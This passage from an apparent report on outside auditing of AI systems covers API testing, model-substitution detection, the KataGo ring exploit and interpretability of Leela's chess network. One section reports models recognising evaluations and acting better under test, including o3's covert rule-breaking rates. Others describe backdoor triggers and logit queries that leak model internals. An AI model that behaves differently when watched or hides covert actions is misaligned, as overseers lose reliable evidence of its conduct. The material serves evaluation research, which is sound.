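Raw data lets people repeat the analysis without the developer's interface. AlphaGo Teach provided such data in an opening book that players could load into other Go software. They couldn't add positions to AlphaGo's analysis, but they could compare its estimates with another program's.

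Developers should also list what they left out and when the system changed. If the Facebook results had come with a dated list of the emergency changes, readers would have known not to treat the algorithm as typical. But developers can't list omissions they haven't noticed, such as the missing data for half of Facebook's US users.

To catch such errors, outsiders need a second way to make the same measurement. It can come from the same company, as Facebook's transparency report did, if it doesn't rely on the same faulty data. For an open language model, another team can train its own autoencoder and see whether the same features appear. For a closed model, only the developer can arrange that. Outsiders with API access can still check whether the model behaves as the tool's findings predict.

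## Querying a model through an API

An API lets outsiders choose the inputs. They can give a model 1,000 questions of their own and count the correct answers, rephrase a question that got an odd reply, or search for failures that the developer never showed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says outside researchers and civil society groups typically have this kind of access, called black-box access. In 2019, OpenAI let the public test a game-playing program in a similar way.

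### OpenAI Five's public Arena

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champions 2–0. Those two games couldn't show whether an unusual strategy would defeat it. OpenAI (2019) knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program and wanted to find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April, it let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called Arena.

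*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, or 99.4%. The human players abandoned 3,140 of those games, often because they were losing but sometimes for technical or personal reasons. Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, fewer than 1% of those that played.

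The first human win against OpenAI's Dota 2 program took 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. A tester who stopped after 450 games would have seen no losses and could have concluded from the 3/n rule that the program lost less than about 0.7% of its games. That would have been correct on average, but one team later won ten games in a row. Such a streak would be practically impossible if every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, so this team had almost certainly found a weakness.

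According to ONE Esports, the team beat OpenAI Five by avoiding fights, attacking along separate paths, and keeping the program's supporting troops away from the players' base. The players also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. Other players used Reddit and Discord to discuss the program's possible weaknesses.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. The results support this, but Arena lasted only four days, and other teams might have learned the winning strategy if it had stayed open. The program supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, so the win rate applies to a restricted version of the game.

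Players could find weaknesses in OpenAI Five, but they couldn't tell from the games alone whether a weakness came from its hand-written scripts or its neural network. The scripts controlled some actions, such as the order in which it bought items, and the network controlled the rest. Brockman said that more training wouldn't fix the weaknesses in the scripts, but that the network could learn to deal with invisibility.

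### What the provider still controls

The company that runs an API, called the provider, may be the model's developer or another company that hosts the model. The provider decides what happens to an input before it reaches the model and to the output afterwards.

Providers can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually don't see. In 2025, the system prompt for xAI's Grok on the social network X changed three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Anyone who tested Grok on X at those times was partly testing the altered instructions.

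Many providers filter inputs and outputs with separate software. If a request for dangerous information fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. Some providers return only a summary of the model's chain of thought, which may leave out the sentence that would explain a strange answer.

Limits on the number of queries matter most for rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations. At 1,000 a day, that takes a month, and the provider might change the model in that time.

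Terms of use determine who can test a model through its API. OpenAI doesn't offer direct API access in countries including China, Russia and Iran, and warns that it may suspend accounts that use the API from unsupported countries. Researchers there sometimes use unofficial resellers, so they can't be sure which model they are testing.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In an early study of changes in a commercial model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version whether numbers were prime, and the first version of their paper reported a large drop in accuracy. The study caused a lot of confusion about what such changes mean, and many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

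All 500 numbers in that first test were prime. The article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. The first test made this change in guessing look like a loss of mathematical ability because it used only primes.

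When Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, so it was right about half the time, but the March version did much better than guessing. These results probably differ from the critics' because the critics had removed composites with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many were easy to recognise, such as even numbers and multiples of five.

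Most of the drop seems to come from missing reasoning. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March version wrote an average of 638 characters, while the June version wrote about four. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%. The missing steps could therefore account for about three quarters of the drop, and a different prompt might have restored them.

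The critics also objected to a programming test in which the June version did worse. That version added text around its code, so the output didn't run as it was, but nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The added text is a problem for a developer whose product depends on clean code, even if the code is correct. But a lower score on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show that a model has lost an ability.

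OpenAI had kept both dated versions available, which made the comparison possible. When a provider changes a model without saying so, outsiders first have to detect the change.

### Testing which model answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking whether an API serves the expected model as a standard statistical problem. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. This can reveal a different model, extra training, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

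Two answers from the same model usually differ because of random sampling, so the test compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. They then calculate

D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

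For example, suppose that two trusted answers match at 20 positions on average, two API answers also match at 20, and a trusted answer and an API answer match at 15. Then D = 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a D of 10, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 10 or more, the auditor concludes that the API serves a different model.

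The test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, so in the median case it detected a real difference about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (model services) that nine companies offered in summer 2024 for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

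A detectable difference may be harmless. On a programming task, larger differences in the answers were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. Still, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different model would. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses. Other researchers can repeat the test with the published code.

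A dishonest provider can make detection much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when only 20% of answers came from a quantized model, the same kind of test caught the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. Text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling quantized models from the originals. Asking a model its name doesn't help much, because the provider can put a false name in the system prompt. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

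Later methods are better at detecting occasional substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it samples. With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Much of the difficulty is avoiding false alarms, because honest providers run the same model with different software and settings. *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

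These audits used open-weight models, which outsiders can copy to make their own trusted reference. For a closed model, outsiders can compare today's API with last month's, or a reseller with the official service, but neither comparison shows whether the official service runs the model the developer described. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints for 16 models, including Claude and GPT models, and estimates what share of a reseller's answers comes from a substitute model.

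Unofficial services that resell API access are a serious problem for research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 187 academic papers that had used any of 17 such services, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the unofficial ones. A fingerprint test can't prove which model answered, but with a gap that large, results from such a service may be weak evidence about the model named in a paper.

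Cai and colleagues suggest running models on secure hardware that can certify the software and weights in use. In their test with many simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. But outsiders can't add this hardware, so they depend on the provider to do it.

### What output probabilities add

Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. An outsider can then see small changes that would otherwise take many sampled answers to detect.

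*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor models for changes. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of differences in hardware, so the method compares averages from repeated requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

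Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found signs of change at several companies. At Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about two per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software, so a detected change is a reason to run other tests and doesn't show that the model behaves differently in any way users care about. The method also requires probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

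One reason for providers to restrict this information is that it can reveal trade secrets. In the last step of its computation, a language model turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

Here g(p) is the list of internal numbers for prompt p, and W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. If h = 4,096 and l = 100,000, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but the lists can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. An outsider who collects complete score lists for more than 4,096 prompts can count those directions to find h, which often indicates the size of the model.

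APIs returned probabilities for only the top few tokens at a time, but some let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. Outsiders could push any token into the top few, read its probability, and calculate what it would have been without the bonus. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave them every token's probability.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used such queries to find that h was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. They recovered each model's whole final layer, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, for under $20. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, separately estimated it at about 4,096. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs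 to make it harder or more expensive. In March 2025, OpenAI still returned up to 20 probabilities per token and Google's Vertex AI up to five, but Anthropic returned none.

Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that providers keep these features, because the same calculations can help customers detect unannounced updates and identify which model produced an output. This is a good reason to offer a small number of top probabilities, which are enough for Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) finds that even the top 20 scores can be enough to predict, better than chance, attributes that the user's question wasn't about. This is useful to an auditor, but it could also expose information that a provider expected to stay hidden.

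### Whether black-box audits are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than access to a model's inputs and outputs, though some parts of their argument are more convincing than others.

Auditors who can only query a model can test only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. Arena is partial evidence against this, since players found a rare weakness without seeing the network. But a team that nearly won could keep what worked and improve the rest, while a backdoor may give no such clues. If its trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, there are about 2 × 10^15 possibilities, and trying a billion a day would take more than 5,000 years. The argument that queries alone aren't enough is therefore very strong for hidden triggers and weaker for failures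 that testers can approach gradually. White-box access doesn't guarantee finding a trigger either, and only experiments can measure how much it helps.

Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately, such as the model and its filters. This is true of an ordinary public API, but a developer can largely solve the problem by letting auditors turn the filters off, though they would still see only inputs and outputs.

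The choice of inputs can also produce misleading results, as it did in the test that used only prime numbers. Researchers who look inside a model also have to choose inputs, so deeper access doesn't remove this problem. Deeper access does help when a developer has trained the model to pass a known test, because the auditor can look for flaws that the answers no longer show. Secret test questions offer some protection without deeper access.

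Auditors with only black-box access can learn something about causes by changing one detail of the input at a time. If a model rates a job application lower when only the applicant's name changes, the name affected the rating. The auditor still doesn't know what process inside the model connected the two, or whether a different name would have the same effect. The auditor can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is just more output and may be wrong.

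In 2021, Google told the European Union that input/output testing would always be a better check than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about source code, because most of a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, but that doesn't justify keeping auditors from studying the weights.

An API is much better for proving that a model has a fault than for proving that it has none, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

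### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness undermines black-box tests for deception. Apollo tests models for deception before release.

If a model can recognise tests, they may not be a fair sample of its behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never deceives users in those, but does so in 10% of all other conversations. Evaluators will then see deception in about 1% of their tests. Running 10,000 more tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about a tenth of the rate in real conversations.

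Apollo and OpenAI measured how reasoning about being tested affects OpenAI's o3 model by editing its chain of thought. When they removed such reasoning, the rate of covert actions (roughly, secretly breaking rules) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Removing text could have raised the rate for other reasons, but the drop after inserting it makes that less likely. Ordinary API users can't edit a model's reasoning like this.

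Reading the chain of thought also misses some cases of evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for signs of it in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Such readings can be mistaken, so Anthropic also suppressed internal signals linked to being tested. When it did this in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

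Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume a model's awareness of being tested always affects black-box results. That may be too sweeping, since a model has little reason to change its behaviour on many ordinary tasks, and o3 still took covert actions when it reasoned about being tested. A failure in a test also remains good evidence, but good behaviour in a black-box test for deception is now weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo asks for access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and activations, and for the ability to suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

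### Testing before release

Most outsiders get access to a model only after the developer has decided to release it. Some evaluators get access earlier, but often for a short time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators had made public. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand.

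| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
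| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In this table, only the access to GPT-5 began early enough to allow the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. The table leaves out evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so its entries may not be typical. In a November 2025 comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute put the longest access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three to five weeks, and xAI said it had given an unnamed evaluator more than five weeks with Grok 4.

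Short deadlines limit which questions evaluators can answer. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Evaluators may also test an earlier version than the public gets, so even careful results may not apply to the released model.

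Early evaluators sometimes get versions of a model with fewer safeguards than the public one. Suppose the public version refuses 98 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus. Evaluators learn something about what an ordinary user can obtain, but very little about what the model knows. A helpful-only version answers all 100, so experts can judge how dangerous the model's knowledge would be if someone got past the safeguards. A complete risk assessment needs both tests, because testing the helpful-only version doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

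OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that cybersecurity and biosafety evaluators tested models both with and without safeguards, and that several other groups could read the chain of thought directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google gave evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro a version without safety filters, while xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai said they had provided helpful-only or base models.

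This deeper access comes with restrictions on publishing. OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. Evaluators who run their own tests on the released model can publish without the company's approval, but they can test it only with its safeguards on and after the company has decided to release it.

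## Open weights: from Leela and KataGo to language models

People who download a model's weights can test it for as long as they like and publish the results without the developer's approval. Go and chess players had this kind of access to superhuman programs by 2018. DeepMind never released AlphaGo or AlphaZero, but it described its methods in enough detail that others could build similar programs, which they gave away.

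### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The original AlphaGo learned partly from hundreds of thousands of games between strong human players. Outsiders had trouble getting that many games, and according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), attempts to replicate the program did not succeed. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, removed this obstacle by learning only from games against itself.

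Volunteers released the first version of Leela Zero on 25 October. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) calls it one of the most faithful reimplementations of AlphaGo Zero. The project didn't have DeepMind's computing power, so members of the public ran software at home that played training games and sent them to a central server. The project trained new networks on these games and adopted a new one only if it did well enough in a match against the current best. Training continued until February 2021. Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess, following AlphaZero.

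Facebook used its own hardware for ELF OpenGo and released the code, the networks and the training games. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that the program beat top professionals 20–0. That record puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its loss rate against such players at about 14%.

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then built KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo with far less computing. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compares the main training runs:

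| Program | Chips | Time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | About 3 days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

Google's TPUs and Nvidia's V100s are different chips, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The other two rows differ by a factor of about 50. Some of that saving came from changes that could help in any game, such as searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves. Other changes were specific to Go, such as training the network to predict which player would own each point on the board.

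These programs confirmed DeepMind's central claim that a program can become superhuman at Go without studying human games. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are better evidence for this than KataGo because they followed the published methods more closely. But KataGo showed that DeepMind's method was far from efficient.

A rebuilt program can't confirm claims about DeepMind's own networks. For example, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Those four hours amounted to about 2.3 TPU-years of computing, because 5,000 TPUs were playing the training games. A volunteer project that takes many months to reach the same strength is consistent with the reported result but can't verify it.

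### The flaw in KataGo

By 2022, KataGo's strongest network had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, and its developers had published versions from throughout the training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to look for terrible mistakes that such a strong program might still make.

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, with two main changes. It played every game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

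A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. Under the computer Go scoring rule KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory and steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and used only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. The exploit is close to a technicality, and the team fixed it by forbidding KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

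They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a much more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. Often that estimate dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

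KataGo usually searches through possible continuations before it moves. The number of visits measures how much searching it does. At 4,096 visits per move, Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best humans. The ring strategy produced these results against the 2022 version without the passing fix:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
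| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but not enough to make KataGo safe. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last two results each come from only 50 games, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure is about 58% to 84%.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied its games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

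Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players were more successful because they could adapt. They have used the strategy to beat both programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt, whose weights aren't public.

### What access the attack needed

Wang and colleagues needed grey-box access to train the adversary, meaning they could give KataGo's network any position and read its move probabilities as often as they liked. They didn't use its weights or gradients.

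They also used older checkpoints of KataGo. A new adversary would have lost almost every game to the finished version, so it started against an early, weak one and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. An API that offered only the finished program with its move probabilities would have met the paper's definition of grey-box access, but might have made the training much harder. Training the ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used, and a commercial provider might have charged for every query or noticed the unusual traffic.

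Once people knew the strategy, they needed only black-box access. Pelrine played the bot like any other opponent.

Explaining the flaw required white-box access. The team compared KataGo's activations in two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups differed sharply in layer 26. Later training against the ring strategy changed the same groups, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake. The team didn't work out the full calculation behind the mistake.

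### Why good games would not have shown it

Someone choosing KataGo's best games would have picked wins, or close fights against strong opponents. Neither would include the ring strategy, because it beats KataGo with moves that would lose to an amateur. The games DeepMind picked to show off AlphaZero could leave out weaknesses in the same way.

A random sample of ordinary games probably wouldn't have helped either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. If 100,000 ordinary games contained no loss of this kind, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such losses in ordinary games below 0.003%. That bound would be correct, but an opponent who knew the strategy could still win almost every time.

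Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether AlphaGo has the flaw, because the company never released the program. AlphaGo Teach covers only openings, and the ring usually appears much later in the game. AlphaGo's published games don't help either, because its opponents were people trying to play well rather than to expose the flaw.

AlphaGo probably has this weakness, at least in the versions that learned only from self-play, since several programs built on the same ideas have it. There is also evidence from a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, which is closer to DeepMind's own system. Wang and colleagues describe a separate project in which Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against this replica. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The replica was therefore exploitable, though not necessarily by building a ring. Anyone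 with a working copy of AlphaGo could settle the question by playing Pelrine's strategy against it a few times.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring strategy, so KataGo's developers had reason to expect a quick fix. Beginning in December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where an opponent was already building a ring. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo had won all 50 of its games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits per move.

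Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but built the ring slightly differently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair, each time training new adversaries against the result:

| Program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
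| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did less well when KataGo searched more.

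In the nine-round experiment, the team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. A developer could truthfully publish those results as proof of a successful repair. But the last adversary won 42% of its games against the final KataGo, after training with about a quarter as much computing. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had seen in training, but a variation that looks minor to a human player could still beat it.

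These repairs did increase the computing needed for attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. To test whether this causes the flaw, Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a transformer, the type of network in most language models, which can connect distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

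This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. The team now suspects self-play, since a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that exploits its blind spots. They haven't tested that by training a strong program another way. Even so, they learned more about the cause of this behaviour than outsiders usually can. To do so, they needed a published training method and 563 GPU-days as well as KataGo's weights.

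### Looking ahead inside Leela's chess network

Leela Chess Zero, like KataGo, normally combines a network with search. But its network can also choose a move in one pass, without trying out continuations. Playing this way, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns in the current position, or it might have learned to work out future moves internally.

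Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found good evidence that Leela looks ahead. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third.

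Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing one square's activations with those from the altered position. This technique, called activation patching, shows whether Leela uses the information stored in that square's activations.

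In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

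The researchers also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy from Leela's activations, compared with 15% from those of a network with random weights.

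Patching is stronger evidence than the probe because it shows that Leela uses the information. All these results apply to hard puzzles that Leela solves, many of which involve sacrificing a piece. Jenner and colleagues don't say that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025) addressed the last question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe predicted the seventh only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. All these experiments took two days on one gaming graphics card.

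### Right answers that the network discards

Leela's network can also find the right move and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) tested which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers if the remaining layers were skipped. It collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles. In 97% of them, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose.

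The correct moves were mostly checks, captures and other forcing moves, which Leela usually replaced with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. They changed the activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had missed and to miss 129 that it had solved.

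This supports their explanation, but they haven't shown exactly how the network implements its preference for safety, and changing some other chess concepts also helped. The full engine is less affected than the network alone because enough search usually recovers the correct move.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a newer Leela network. Lin and colleagues broke the network's calculations into thousands of simpler features and examined a position where White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. They traced the low probability to features that put too much weight on defending one of White's pawns.

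Leela's activations show that it had found the solution to many of these puzzles, so it needs a better way of choosing between its candidate moves. An outsider who saw only the final moves would conclude that Leela couldn't solve the puzzles.

### What weights allow with language models

Open weights let researchers do the same kinds of experiment on language models. Because the downloaded version never changes, researchers can also repeat a run almost exactly by fixing the random choices and using the same software and hardware. But Gao and colleagues found that companies that host open models sometimes serve altered versions, so researchers have to run the model themselves to be sure it is unchanged.

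Language models can also discard correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite Halawi and colleagues (2024), who gave models prompts containing examples with wrong answers. The models' middle layers contained the correct answer, but later layers replaced it with one that followed the bad examples. Wang and colleagues (2026, a different Wang) found the same pattern in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

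Through an API, researchers could ask the same question with and without the user's mistaken opinion, and so show that the opinion changed the answer. They need access to activations to see whether the model had computed the correct answer before dropping it. This matters for fixing the problem, because a model that already computes the correct answer may need only a small adjustment to its late layers.

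Sandmann and colleagues also cite *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues (2025), on factual knowledge that language models hold internally but don't express in their answers. An evaluator who relied only on the answers would underestimate such a model's knowledge, and someone else might later find a prompt that brings it out.

Researchers can use fine-tuning to test what causes a model's behaviour. If they suspect that a certain kind of document makes a model deceptive, they can train a copy on such documents and compare it with the original. A more deceptive copy would show that the documents can have this effect. To find out whether they had it in the original training, researchers would also need to know what the model was trained on.

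### Missing data and large models

Developers who release weights rarely publish the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included one. KataGo's developers, by contrast, published their code and training data as well as the weights.

A few language models are equally open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia releases much but not all of their data. Researchers who want to trace a behaviour to particular documents will learn most from the fully open models, but they usually worry about other models.

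Size is another obstacle. The Leela network that Jenner and Cruz studied has 109 million parameters, while Amazon's Ergo, a leading American open model, has about 1.1 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, Ergo takes up about 2.2 terabytes, so holding it requires about 28 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Recording activations or fine-tuning requires more memory. Many academics therefore work on much smaller models, even when the largest models' weights are free.

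### How far open models trail closed ones

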